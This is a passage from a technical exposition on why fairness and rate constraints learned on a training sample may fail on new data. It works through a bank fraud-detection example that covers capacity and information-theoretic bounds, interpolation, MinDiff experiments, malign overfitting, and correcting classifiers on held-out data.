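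Rademacher complexity measures capacity on the data at hand. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2026) defines it by giving each case a random sign, plus or minus, and finding the model whose losses line up best with the signs. The complexity is the average of this best match over many draws. If the loss is 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag, a single fixed detector scores zero on average. The 200 candidates score about 0.045, because one of them will happen to flag more pluses than minuses. A class that can produce every pattern flags all the pluses and scores 0.5. The standard bound on the gap is twice the complexity plus a term for the confidence level, so a complexity of 0.5 allows a gap of 100 points, which makes the bound useless.

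Near-copies of a model hardly raise this score, so the objection about dependent candidates doesn't apply to it. The score can also be small for a class with infinitely many parameters if something else keeps the models simple. Rahimi and colleagues work with kernel models, which are linear models in a very large space of transformed features. If every model in the class has a norm (the overall size of its weights) of at most Q, the complexity of the class is at most κQ/√n, where κ depends on the kernel. Doubling Q therefore requires four times as much data to keep the same bound.

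### Capacity and equalized odds

Woodworth and colleagues applied this reasoning to equalized odds. Their one-sample procedure searches a class for the model with the fewest training errors, among those whose largest difference between groups is below a tolerance αₙ on the sample. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

population difference ≤ αₙ + C × √((VC + log(1/δ)) / (n × P))

Here C is an unspecified constant, VC is the VC dimension, and P is again the population share of the rarest combination of group and label. The statement in their main text omits P under the root, but the proof includes it. Their bound for a fixed classifier had no VC term; this one does because the classifier is chosen by searching.

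Their bound on the loss in accuracy has n under the root, while the bound for the constraint has n × P, where P is the rarest combination's share of the population. If that share is 1%, the error term for the constraint is ten times the one for accuracy, apart from constants. A class of classifiers can therefore be small enough for accuracy to generalise but too large for the constraint to generalise.

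Upper bounds can be loose, so Woodworth and colleagues also constructed a case in which the harm occurs. In the bank example, one detector makes mistakes on the same small share of each group. Many others are perfect except that each misses 10% of the fraud in group B. Suppose the training set contains 40 frauds from group B. Each of these other detectors catches all 40 with probability 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%, so among 1,000 of them about 15 make no mistakes on the sample. Those 15 also show no difference between groups on the sample, so they satisfy the constraint. The fair detector almost certainly makes at least one mistake on the sample, so training selects one of the 15 instead.

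Their theorem for this kind of case covers a finite class of N models. With probability at least one half, the selected model's difference between groups in the population is at least

3 × log((N − 1)/5) / (4 × n × P)

With 40 people expected in the rarest combination, this comes to 9.9 points for 1,001 models and 22.9 points for a million.

The lower bound has no square root, so it falls in proportion to 1/n, while the upper bound falls only with 1/√n. With 4,000 people in the rarest combination and 1,001 models, the lower bound is 0.1 points, but the square root in the upper bound can reach nearly 6 points at 95% confidence, before multiplying by C. Woodworth and colleagues write that the lower bound suggests their upper bound depends on the right quantities. This is fair for capacity, since both bounds grow with it, but the theorem does not establish how quickly more data shrinks the gap.

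### How much the model depends on the sample

VC dimension describes a class of models and ignores what the training algorithm does with it. An algorithm that returned the same enormous network whatever the data would have no gap on average, because it never uses the sample to choose. Laakom and colleagues therefore replace capacity with mutual information: how much the sample reduces one's uncertainty about which model will come out of training. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Their bound for demographic parity depends on the group sizes, and for two equally large groups it works out at roughly

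average gap ≤ √(8 × information / n)

Picking one of 200 fixed candidates can reveal at most log 200, or 5.3 nats, about the sample. With 10,000 cases, the bound is then 6.5 points, or 18 points if one group has only a tenth of the cases. This information concerns people's features and group membership but not their true labels, which demographic parity doesn't use.

For a neural network with continuous parameters, this quantity can be infinite and is hard to estimate anyway. Laakom and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping examples into pairs and flipping a coin to decide which member of each pair is used for training and which for testing. They then measure how much information the trained model contains about the coin flips. Each flip contains at most 0.69 nats, so the total is finite. They report that bounds of this kind came close to the measured gaps in their experiments on COMPAS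 and Adult.

The demographic parity theorem in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* has a similar form. If the model contains at most κ nats of information about the features and groups in the sample (this κ has nothing to do with the kernel constant above), and the two groups make up shares p₀ and p₁ of the population, then

average |population difference − sample difference| ≤ (1/p₀ + 1/p₁) × √((κ + log 2) / (2n))

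By this formula, keeping the average error to at most 5 points with equally sized groups requires about 2,200 cases for a fixed model and about 19,000 for a model chosen from 200 candidates. If one group makes up a tenth of the population, the model chosen from 200 candidates requires about 148,000. These sample sizes limit only the average error over possible samples, so the error on a particular sample can still exceed 5 points.

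A corollary about repeated use of the same data may be more useful to developers. Each time a team looks at the results and adjusts something, information about the sample leaks into the next version, and the amounts add up. If 50 rounds each contribute one nat, κ is 50 and equal-sized groups need about 162,000 cases. Choosing the best of several saved versions, or stopping early because the numbers look good, also leaks information. Even a fair model can contain a lot of information about the sample, because it can memorise everyone's features while revealing almost nothing about who belongs to which group.

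The information view explains why a huge network doesn't necessarily have a large gap. It is less useful for predicting the gap before training, because a developer can only find out how much a network depends on its sample by training it, often many times.

### Training to a stricter limit

The simplest remedy is a safety margin. If the true rate may be t percentage points above the measured one, the bank can train to a limit of 10% minus t. With 400 honest applicants, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of 3.9% for one fixed detector and −0.2% for 200 candidates, which no detector can meet.

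Part of the problem is that Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest possible case, a rate of 50%. The bank can instead use the binomial distribution directly. With 200 candidates, it sets the pass mark so that a detector with a true rate above 10% passes with probability at most 0.05/200. By the union bound, the chance that any such detector passes is then at most 5%.

| Candidates | Most flags allowed among 400 honest applicants | Training limit |
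| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29 | 7.25% |
| 200 | 20 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 11 | 2.75% |

A classifier can meet these limits, but they reduce its accuracy, as the accidental margin did for the hinge-trained model on the business listings. A bank that trains its classifier to flag at most 5% misses the extra fraud it could have caught by flagging up to 10%.

For some constraints, no margin is possible. Suppose the bank requires a recall of at least 95% in group B, which has 40 frauds in the sample. A detector with a true recall of exactly 95% catches all 40 with a probability of 13%, so even a perfect score doesn't establish the requirement at 95% confidence. Establishing it takes at least 59 frauds for a single fixed detector and at least 162 for one chosen from 200, and the detector has to catch all of them. Two constraints can also be impossible to satisfy together, for example if no detector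 in the class reaches the required recall while flagging only 5% of honest applicants. A requirement of exactly equal rates can't be made any stricter, so it can't be given a margin either.

Some of the theory loosens the limit instead. The best detector that truly complies will usually be right at the 10% limit, so sampling noise alone will often make it appear to violate the limit. To prove that training does nearly as well as this detector, one has to loosen the limit on the sample so that the detector still qualifies. Woodworth and colleagues do this with a tolerance αₙ, which is large enough that a perfectly fair model passes with high probability.

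*Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) addresses the bank's problem of missing as little fraud as possible under a limit on false alarms. Earlier methods relaxed the limit when applying it to the sample, whereas this paper's method keeps the true false positive rate below the original limit with high probability. A negative result in the paper suggests that meeting the limit this strictly is hard to combine with a guarantee on missed fraud, and the method achieves both only by replacing the error counts with a convex surrogate.

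### What theory guarantees from one sample

In learning theory, a class of models is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable if enough data will produce, with high probability, a model nearly as accurate as the best in the class. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020) added constraints to this definition. For every tolerance ε and failure probability δ, some sample size must be enough to produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model that violates the constraints by at most ε and has a loss within ε of the best compliant model's. For the bank, this allows a false positive rate of up to 10% plus ε.

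The paper argues that obtaining such models is no harder than ordinary learning. Small groups can still be a problem, because the definition counts samples separately for each constraint. If frauds from group B make up 0.2% of applications, getting 1,000 examples for their constraint takes about 500,000 applications.

Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, bounded the error in the optimal value, which is the loss at which the contest between the fitting player and the multiplier player should settle. The part of their bound that comes from sampling is

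(1 + sum of the multipliers' sizes) × uniform error

where the uniform error is the largest difference between sample and population averages over all models in the class, for the smallest of the samples. A constraint that is expensive to meet has a large multiplier and amplifies the noise. With a uniform error of 0.01, a multiplier of 1 gives 0.02 and a multiplier of 20 gives 0.21. Another part of the bound shrinks as the class gets richer, because a rich class comes closer to the ideal solution, but the uniform error typically grows. More capacity is therefore not always worse.

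The result assumes that the model class has limited VC dimension or Rademacher complexity and that the constraints leave some slack, which for upper limits means that at least one model meets all of them strictly. The losses must also be Lipschitz, so that a small change in a score can't make them jump. A flag count does jump, so the guarantee covers a smooth surrogate and not the false positive rate itself. In their fairness experiments, Barthakur and Chamon replaced the counts with a sigmoid, a smooth step. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't show whether any particular trained model satisfies the constraints, although training did produce models that satisfied them in their experiments.

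Rahimi and colleagues then analyze the trained model. They let the maximum norm of their kernel models grow with the sample size n, for instance as n^(1/4), which is slow enough for the Rademacher complexity to vanish. Their assumptions resemble those of Barthakur and Chamon, with an extra condition on how the solutions found on samples behave as n grows. Under these assumptions, the trained model's violations eventually fall to at most a constant that they call the closure-realization gap.

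The two detectors from the turn-taking example illustrate this constant. At a multiplier of 0.5, detector A, with a violation of +0.04, and detector B, with −0.06, are equally good choices for the fitting player. The multiplier determines only that the violation is an average of these two, so it could be anywhere between them. The value in that range furthest from both is −0.01, 0.05 away from each, so the constant is 0.05. Even with unlimited data, training might return A, which violates the constraint. If all the fitting player's best choices have the same violations, the constant is zero and one model is enough.

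Earlier guarantees for non-convex problems also left a residual error. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) states that the residual in its guarantee affects only the loss, not how well the model meets the constraints. Rahimi and colleagues disagree and describe guarantees of this type as leaving a residual violation that no amount of data removes.

A practical weakness of their guarantee is that the sample size it requires depends on the population, and they prove that no single sample size works for every population with classes as rich as theirs. One of the unknowns is ξ, the amount of room that some model has on all the constraints at once. Their limit on the size of the multipliers is 4M/ξ, where M is the largest possible loss. With M = 1, the limit is 40 if ξ is 0.10 and 200 if ξ is 0.02. A safety margin uses up some of this room. If the bank trains to 5% instead of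 10%, the most room any detector can have falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and the limit doubles, so the theory requires more data. The bank doesn't know ξ for its population and can't tell from the theorem whether 20,000 applications are enough.

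## What happens when the model fits its training data perfectly

A model with enough capacity can classify every training example correctly, which researchers call interpolation. If the fraud detector does this, it flags none of the 1,000 honest applicants in its training set, so its violation there is −0.10, the lowest possible value. If it then flags 13% of new honest applicants, its violation in the population is +0.03. The constraint gap is 13 points, equal to the detector's false positive rate in the population.

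If a detector flags no honest applicants in training, lowering the training limit from 10% to 5%, or even 0%, as a safety margin no longer helps, because the detector already meets the lower limit. Constraints that compare groups also lose their effect. Without training errors, the false positive rate and the false negative rate (the share of frauds that the detector misses) are zero in every group, so the detector satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds exactly. Many parameter values may fit the training set perfectly but differ greatly in how they treat new applicants from group B. They all satisfy the constraint in training, so the constraint can't help training select the fairer ones, and a multiplier that responds to training violations falls to zero.

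This can happen with small models on ordinary tables of data. Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *OxonFair*, trained three tree-based models with default settings and used Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, to equalise recall between groups:

| Model and dataset | Training accuracy | Difference in recall, training | Difference in recall, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree, Adult | 100% | 0% | 8.8% |
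| Random forest, Adult | 100% | 0% | 7.5% |
| XGBoost, heart attack records | 100% | 0% | 11.8% |

Fairlearn had no training disparity to correct in any of the three cases.

Some of the evidence from image networks is weaker than it looks. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) trained networks to recognise five conditions in chest X-rays, with penalties on differences between men and women. They measured AUC, the probability that a network scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Without a penalty, the average difference in AUC between men and women was 0.002 in training and 0.047 on the test set. With an equalized odds penalty, it was still 0.002 in training but 0.087 on the test set. However, the test set had only 234 images. On about 45,000 held-out images, the difference was 0.007 with or without the penalty,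 so the penalty probably had no effect.

### Demographic parity is an exception

Even a perfect detector violates demographic parity when fraud is more common in one group than in the other. If 2% of applications from group A and 6% from group B are fraudulent, its flagging rates differ by 4 percentage points. With 1,000 applications per group, it would have to make at least 30 mistakes to meet a constraint that allows a difference of 1 point. The constraint therefore keeps influencing training however flexible the model is. Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) likewise exempt demographic parity from the problem they describe in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*.

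A model that satisfies parity on the training set may still violate it on new data. A flexible model could make its 30 mistakes on 30 applicants it has memorised, which would not improve parity among new applicants. The parity penalties that Laakom and colleagues tested on COMPAS left a gap between training and test data.

### MinDiff on small and large networks

Veldanda and colleagues studied how a fairness penalty behaves as a network grows from too small to interpolate to more than large enough. They used MinDiff, a method in the toolkit of the machine learning library TensorFlow. It minimises

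ordinary loss + λ × distance between the two groups' scores

where the distance compares the distributions of scores that the model gives to each group's positive examples, including those it misses. If the distributions match, both groups have the same false negative rate at any threshold. The weight λ stays fixed during training, and Veldanda and colleagues tried 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

One of their datasets was Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, but a minority appear over the other background. The model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background was the sensitive attribute. The model was a logistic regression on m random combinations of features from a pretrained network, with m between 10 and 10,000. It began to fit the 4,795 training images perfectly when m reached about 400.

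The other dataset was CelebA, with the same task (recognising blond hair) and the same groups as in the FIFA experiments. Only 15% of the people in it are blond, and only 6% of those are men. Veldanda and colleagues trained a whole ResNet-18 and varied the width of its first block from 1 to 64 channels. Interpolation began at a width of 11.

On Waterbirds, the penalty substantially reduced the difference in false negative rates for models below the interpolation threshold and had no visible effect above it. The CelebA results on test data, averaged over ten runs, were less clear-cut:

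| Width | Difference, λ = 0 | Difference, λ = 1.5 | Error, λ = 0 | Error, λ = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 48.8 points | 37.1 points | 4.74% | 5.47% |
| 9 | 44.8 | 42.4 | 5.31% | 5.52% |
| 13 (interpolates) | 42.8 | 43.1 | 5.52% | 5.67% |
| 19 (interpolates) | 44.0 | 41.3 | 5.36% | 5.45% |
| 64 (interpolates) | 42.5 | 41.6 | 4.99% | 5.40% |

The penalty cut the difference by almost 12 points at width 5 but by only 1 at width 64, although the networks that interpolated had no difference on the training set. The drop at width 9 is no larger than the drop at width 19, and both are within the noise, so the contrast on CelebA depends mostly on the smallest networks. Even in those networks, blond men fared far worse than blond women.

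The training curves show when the penalty stops having an effect. An untrained network guesses at random, so its error rates hardly differ between groups, but the difference grows as the network learns. In the interpolating network, both the ordinary loss and the difference reached zero after about 20,000 of the 48,000 training steps, so MinDiff had nothing left to minimise. The penalty was active before that, but the network could presumably lower it by memorising the roughly 1,500 blond men in the training set, which also lowers the ordinary loss.

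A Waterbirds experiment in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) provides some direct evidence of such memorisation. Disturbing a single influential neuron reduced training accuracy by about 9% and 6% in the two minority groups, while accuracy in the majority groups barely fell or even rose. If the network had learned a general rule for the minority groups, their accuracy would probably depend less on one neuron.

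A penalty can also vanish when the model memorises only the examples that the penalty uses. In an experiment on the Adult dataset, *FRAPPE* (2023) gave MinDiff the sensitive attribute for 0.1% of the training data, a few dozen people, while the ordinary loss used all the training examples. The difference in false positive rates soon vanished on the training data but kept growing on the test data.

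### Keeping the training loss above zero

If the penalty stops working because the loss reaches zero, an obvious remedy is to keep the loss above zero. Veldanda and colleagues combined MinDiff with three standard ways of limiting overfitting. Weight decay penalises large parameter values. Early stopping ends training once the loss on held-out data starts to rise. Flooding replaces the ordinary loss L with |L − b| + b, where b is a chosen floor. With b = 0.1, a loss of 0.06 counts as 0.14, so the next training step pushes the loss back up towards 0.1.

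To compare the results fairly, they set a separate threshold for each group on held-out data, so that the false negative rates differed by at most 10 points, and then measured the test error. On CelebA, it was:

| Training method | Width 5 | Width 19 | Width 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No MinDiff | 5.92% | 6.51% | 5.76% |
| MinDiff, λ = 1.5 | 6.36% | 6.54% | 6.07% |
| with weight decay of 0.001 | 5.82% | 6.53% | 5.08% |
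| with weight decay of 0.1 | 6.15% | 5.82% | 6.57% |
| with early stopping | 6.37% | 5.63% | 4.70% |
| with flooding at 0.1 | 6.30% | 5.25% | 4.67% |

By this measure, MinDiff alone was no better than ordinary training at any of the three widths. With flooding or early stopping, the widest network performed best. Flooding and early stopping had nearly the same error at λ = 1.5, but at λ = 0.5 the error was 4.80% with flooding and 5.45% with early stopping. On Waterbirds, by contrast, early stopping and weight decay helped considerably, and flooding helped only a little.

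Developers therefore have to try several methods, and the settings matter as much as the choice of method. The stronger weight decay helped at width 19 but hurt at width 64. On CelebA, early stopping worked much better when it monitored the ordinary loss than the total loss, including the penalty. The CelebA tables have no rows for flooding or early stopping without MinDiff, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to the fairness penalty.

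### A setting where every interpolating method fails

These experiments don't show whether a better training method could find a model that fits its training data perfectly and also satisfies the constraint on test data. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved in *Malign Overfitting* that in some settings no training method can, even though such a model exists.

In terms of the bank, suppose that applications come from two regions. Genuine signs of fraud, such as forged payslips, work equally well in both. In region 1, fraudsters also tend to apply at night, but in region 2 the hour is uninformative. The features x of an application are

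x = y × μ_c + y × θ × μ_s + noise

where y is +1 for a fraud and −1 for an honest application, with equal probability. The vector μ_c is the core signal (the payslips) and μ_s is the spurious one (the hour). θ is 1 in region 1 and 0 in region 2. The detector is linear, so its score is the inner product of x with a weight vector w. The average score of a fraud is then w·μ_c + θ(w·μ_s), and only a detector with w·μ_s = 0 scores frauds equally in both regions.

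The theorem applies when there are far more features than applications and the spurious signal is sufficiently stronger than the core signal. Each application then contains a lot of noise that no other application shares. The proof first shows that w can be treated as a weighted sum of training examples. Any other part of w has almost no effect on predictions for new cases, because the data contain no information about how that part relates to the signals. The proof then shows that the sum must give substantial total weight to the applications from region 1 to classify every training example correctly by some margin. These applications all contain the spurious signal, pointing the same way, so it accumulates in w.

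With 99% probability, w·μ_s is at least as large as w·μ_c. In that case, frauds in region 1 score on average at least twice as high as frauds in region 2. If the detector misses 16% of frauds in region 2, it misses at most 2.3% in region 1. In a third region where fraudsters avoid nighttime (a negative θ), it may do no better than random guessing.

A detector that used only the core signal would also fit the training data perfectly. But with so many features, no algorithm can reliably distinguish it from the other detectors that fit perfectly. This result covers every method that separates the training data by more than a set margin, which can be very small, whereas earlier negative results covered particular methods, such as choosing the widest possible margin.

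Wald and colleagues also propose a procedure that works in this setting. It randomly splits each region's data in half and uses the two halves for different purposes:

1. On the first halves, it builds one linear detector per region by averaging the applications, with the sign of the honest ones reversed. These detectors may interpolate.
2. On the second halves, it combines the two detectors with weights v₁ and v₂, chosen to classify as well as possible while giving frauds the same average score in both regions.

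With unlimited data, the constraint in the second step requires v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ = 0. Since θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, v₁ must be zero, and the procedure uses only the detector from region 2, which never learned about the hour. The resulting classifier no longer fits every application from region 1, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The second step adjusts only two numbers, too few to memorise hundreds of applications, so the disparity it measures is informative.

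In simulations with 800 and 100 examples in the two regions, five established methods for removing spurious signals beat ordinary training when there were few features. As the number of features grew, they began to fit the training data perfectly and lost their advantage, while the two-step procedure stayed accurate. On Waterbirds, with MinDiff as the penalty, the two-step procedure reduced the difference in false negative rates by 20% on average at every width. This result supports adjusting only a few parameters under the constraint, but it doesn't test the benefit of splitting the data, because Wald and colleagues used the whole training set for both steps.

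### How far the linear result carries over

Wald and colleagues leave non-linear models to future work, though they argue that a method that fails in the simple linear case is unlikely to succeed in harder ones. The theorem shows only that bad settings exist, and its proof assumes that the number of features is at least on the order of the sample size squared. On Waterbirds, the penalty already failed at about 1,000 features with 4,795 images, so the problem can occur with far fewer features than the proof assumes.

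Chen, Wang and Kolar (2020) proved in *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints* that very wide, non-linear two-layer networks can come close to meeting constraints of this kind. But they define the constraints as averages over whole distributions, and their algorithm draws its examples from those distributions. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a network that meets its constraints by memorising a fixed training set.

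In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of memorisation by training a model on simulated data. A spurious feature matched the label in 90% of cases and was easier to learn than the core feature. Without noise specific to each example, the model used the spurious feature first, then had to learn the core feature to get the remaining 10% right. When the examples did have such noise, the model memorised the exceptions without needing the core feature.

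### Why good average accuracy is not enough

Large models often predict well on new data despite interpolating, or fitting their training data perfectly. Researchers call this benign overfitting. It also occurred in the CelebA networks trained without MinDiff, where test error among the interpolating networks fell from 5.52% at width 13 to 4.99% at width 64. Accuracy alone would therefore favour the wider networks, but the difference between blond men and women stayed at about 43 points.

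Blond men make up about 0.9% of the images in CelebA, so misclassifying half of them adds less than half a percentage point to a network's average error. Bayat and colleagues list an ordinarily trained model with 95.6% average accuracy on CelebA and 47.2% accuracy on its worst group.

Overfitting also affects small classes more than large ones. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, analysed linear classifiers that separate their training data perfectly. Each class's scores follow a bell curve on new data. On the training data, they follow the same curve, except that every score that would have fallen short of the margin is on the margin instead. In a simulation where the smaller class made up 15% of 10,000 examples, more than half of that class had scores shifted in this way, so its training accuracy of 100% was a poor guide to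 its accuracy on new cases. Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern in the final layers of pretrained image and text networks, which developers often retrain on their own data.

*Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2025) shows that overfitting in these networks can be harmless for one class and harmful for another. If signal and noise are equally strong in two classes, the outcome for each class depends partly on the square of its number of training examples, divided by the number in the other class. For classes of 10,000 and 100 examples, this ratio is a million for the large class and 1 for the small one. If the ratio is too low and the noise the network memorises doesn't help, the class's test error stays above a fixed level even though the network fits its training examples.

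### Larger and fine-tuned models

More recent models are much larger than the CelebA networks, but size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that classify images by matching them to text descriptions. The rank correlation between a model's size and its accuracy was 0.68 on ImageNet, a general image recognition test. For worst-group accuracy, it was 0.48 on CelebA and only 0.05 on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object can mislead the model. When only size varied, larger models gained an average of 2.6 points on ImageNet and lost an average of 4.2 points in the worst group on UrbanCars, although gains and losses on UrbanCars were almost equally common. The amount and quality of training data predicted worst-group accuracy better than size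 did. None of these models were trained on the test tasks, so the results concern size rather than interpolation.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared ResNets with 18 to 101 layers on seven datasets. The larger networks tended to be slightly more accurate overall, but neither their fairness nor their accuracy on the worst-performing group improved consistently.

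Fine-tuning doesn't reliably help either. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) studied classifiers that return a set of labels meant to include the right one 90% of the time. In one case, the sets included it for 89% of all test images but for only 51% of waterbirds on land. Retraining a whole ResNet-50 did not change the general pattern, but setting a separate threshold for each group on held-out data removed most of the shortfall.

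In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues left the trained network unchanged and used a held-out fifth of the training data to fit a small correction to its scores. Like the second step of Wald and colleagues' procedure, the correction has few adjustable numbers, but it enforces no constraint and doesn't require information about people's groups. Worst-group accuracy rose 6.1 points from 72.1% on intensive care records, but only 0.9 points on a registry of heart patients, where it was already 93.3%.

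## Correcting a trained classifier on held-out data

If a detector fits its training data perfectly, no honest applicant in the training set scores above its cut-off, so the bank can't use the training scores to choose a better cut-off. But a detector that flags 13% of new honest applicants will also flag about 13% of the honest applicants in a held-out set, so the bank can raise the cut-off until that share is low enough.

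Developers can fit a complex model on one part of the data, freeze it, and then fit a very simple correction on the other part. Because nobody used the held-out cases to choose the model, it is a single fixed function for those cases, however many parameters it has. Developers use them only to choose the correction, so the constraint gap on the held-out set depends on the few numbers in the correction. The drawback is that a new cut-off can't improve how the detector ranks applicants. If the detector can barely tell fraudulent applicants from honest ones, a higher cut-off will enforce the limit but miss a lot of fraud.

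### Choosing one cut-off

The obvious method is to pick the lowest cut-off that flags at most 10% of the held-out honest applicants. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, showed how often such methods fail. In their simulation, the scores of negative cases follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of positive cases follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. They trained no model and only had to choose a cut-off. They drew 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each and set the cut-off on each dataset so that it flagged at most 5% of the negatives. The actual false positive rate was below 5% in only about half of the datasets. Averaging the rate over five subsets of the data (cross-validation) worked no better.

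Neyman-Pearson classification means minimising one kind of error under a limit on the other, as the bank wants to do. Tong and colleagues propose an "umbrella algorithm" for it that works with any classifier that produces scores:

1. Split the honest applicants at random into two halves, and train the detector on one half together with all the frauds.
2. Score the n honest applicants in the other half and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
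3. Use the k-th lowest score as the cut-off, where k is the smallest rank that keeps the probability of a violation at or below a chosen δ, such as 5%.

For a 10% limit, the probability of a violation at rank k is at most

Σ (from j = k to n) of C(n, j) × 0.9ʲ × 0.1ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j applicants out of n. To see why, consider the ideal cut-off, which exactly 10% of all honest applicants in the population exceed. Each held-out applicant scores below it with probability 0.9. The k-th lowest score is too low only if at least k of the n held-out scores are below the ideal cut-off, and the sum is the probability of that. Nothing in it depends on the detector's capacity or on how the scores are distributed.

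The strictest cut-off the algorithm can choose is the highest held-out score. It is too low only if all n scores are below the ideal cut-off, which has probability 0.9ⁿ. For 95% confidence this must be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.9 = 28.4

and the bank needs at least 29 held-out honest applicants. (The paper prints 45 for this case, which is the answer for a 5% limit at 90% confidence; it has swapped the two examples.) With 28 or fewer, no rank gives the guarantee.

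So few applicants are enough for the limit, but the bank pays for it in missed fraud. If honest applicants and frauds have the two bell curves of the simulation, a cut-off at exactly 10% misses 24% of frauds. The umbrella algorithm gives these averages for a 10% limit at 95% confidence:

| Held-out honest applicants | Flags allowed among them | True false positive rate | Fraud missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
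| 29 | 0 | 3.3% | 51% |
| 100 | 4 | 5.0% | 38% |
| 400 | 29 | 7.5% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 84 | 8.5% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 950 | 9.5% | 25% |

The limit of 29 flags among 400 applicants is the same as for a single detector fixed in advance, however large the network is. Choosing from 400 possible cut-offs doesn't lower this limit because the cut-offs are ordered. A lower cut-off flags everyone that a higher one flags, so having many cut-offs doesn't create many separate chances of a misleading result.

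The guarantee covers only one network, though. Setting cut-offs for 200 networks on the same 400 applicants and keeping the best would again favour networks that did well by chance.

Tong and colleagues also applied the method to forecasts of state-led mass killings, where the aim was to limit missed killings. Only 60 of the 6,365 observations preceded a mass killing, which leaves 30 for setting the cut-off. With a random forest, the best of the three classifiers they tried, a 20% limit on missed killings at 90% confidence came with false alarms in up to about 40% of the other cases.

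### When cases are scarce or mislabelled

Some datasets are too small for the ranking method. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, describe a study of 181 lung cancer patients, of whom 31 had mesothelioma. A 5% limit on missed mesotheliomas at 95% confidence requires 59 held-out mesothelioma cases, nearly twice as many as the study has. Their alternative assumes that the features follow normal distributions with the same spread and correlations in both classes, and calculates the cut-off from that assumption. It has no minimum sample size. In their simulations it did better than the ranking method with small samples and worse as the number of features grew. Its guarantee depends on the assumption about the features, which the ranking method doesn't need.

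They also looked at how to divide the data. A larger training share improves the ranking, while a larger held-out share brings the cut-off closer to the limit. They try nine proportions, from 10% to 90%, and keep the one that gives the fewest errors of the type without a limit. They acknowledge that the guarantee fails if one picks the proportion separately for each dataset before setting the cut-off. A bank could avoid this by using last year's applications to choose the proportion.

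Wrong labels can push the cut-off up, because "honest" applicants in the held-out set who are actually uncaught frauds tend to have high scores. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that the umbrella algorithm is then stricter than necessary, and corrects this by choosing a lower-ranked score as the cut-off. With this correction, the probability of a violation can exceed δ by a small amount that vanishes as the samples grow. *HNPclassifier* (2026), a package for the statistical language R, extends the umbrella algorithm to several classes ordered by importance, with the same minimum sample size for each class it protects.

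### Equalising error rates between groups

A single cut-off can't make two groups' error rates equal. Along with equalized odds, Hardt and colleagues proposed a correction that randomly overrides some of a trained detector's decisions. With two groups, the correction has four settings. Each group has one probability of flagging an applicant whom the detector flagged and another of flagging an applicant whom it passed.

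Suppose the detector flags 6% of honest applicants and 80% of frauds in group A, but 10% of honest applicants and 70% of frauds in group B. The best correction is:

| | Flag if the detector flagged | Flag if the detector passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 0.862 | 0.051 |
| Group B | 1 | 0 |

In group A, the false positive rate becomes 0.862 × 6% + 0.051 × 94%, or about 10%, and recall becomes 0.862 × 80% + 0.051 × 20%, or about 70%. Both now match group B. Finding the four settings is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly. The correction helps nobody in group B, and it makes the detector worse for group A, partly because it randomly flags about one in twenty of the group A applicants whom the detector had passed.

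If the bank has scores as well as decisions, it can do better by giving each group its own cut-off. Hardt and colleagues show that equal opportunity needs only one fixed cut-off per group when the scores are continuous. Equalized odds may require choosing randomly between cut-offs, but never needs more than two per group. At any given false positive rate, the corrected classifier's recall is that of the group it serves worst, which Hardt and colleagues see as an incentive to improve predictions for every group.

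They also prove that correction is nearly optimal when the scores are close to the true probabilities of fraud. They measure closeness by comparing, at every cut-off, the share of people whose score is above it with the share whose true probability is above it, separately for each combination of group and label. If the largest difference is d, the corrected classifier's expected loss is at most 2√2 × d above that of the best classifier with equalized odds. A difference of 0.01 therefore adds at most about 0.028 to the expected loss.

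Hardt and colleagues assumed that the rates were known and ignored sampling error. For the four-setting correction, the error is easy to control, because each corrected rate is

flag-if-flagged × original rate + flag-if-passed × (1 − original rate)

Both settings are between 0 and 1, so the error in the corrected rate can't be larger than the error in the measured original rate. The bank has to measure only four numbers, the false positive rate and recall in each group. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 1,000 held-out people in each combination of group and label, all four measurements are within 5 percentage points of the true values with 95% confidence. With 10,000, they are within 1.6 points. The same error bounds apply to the corrected rates for every choice of the four settings at once.

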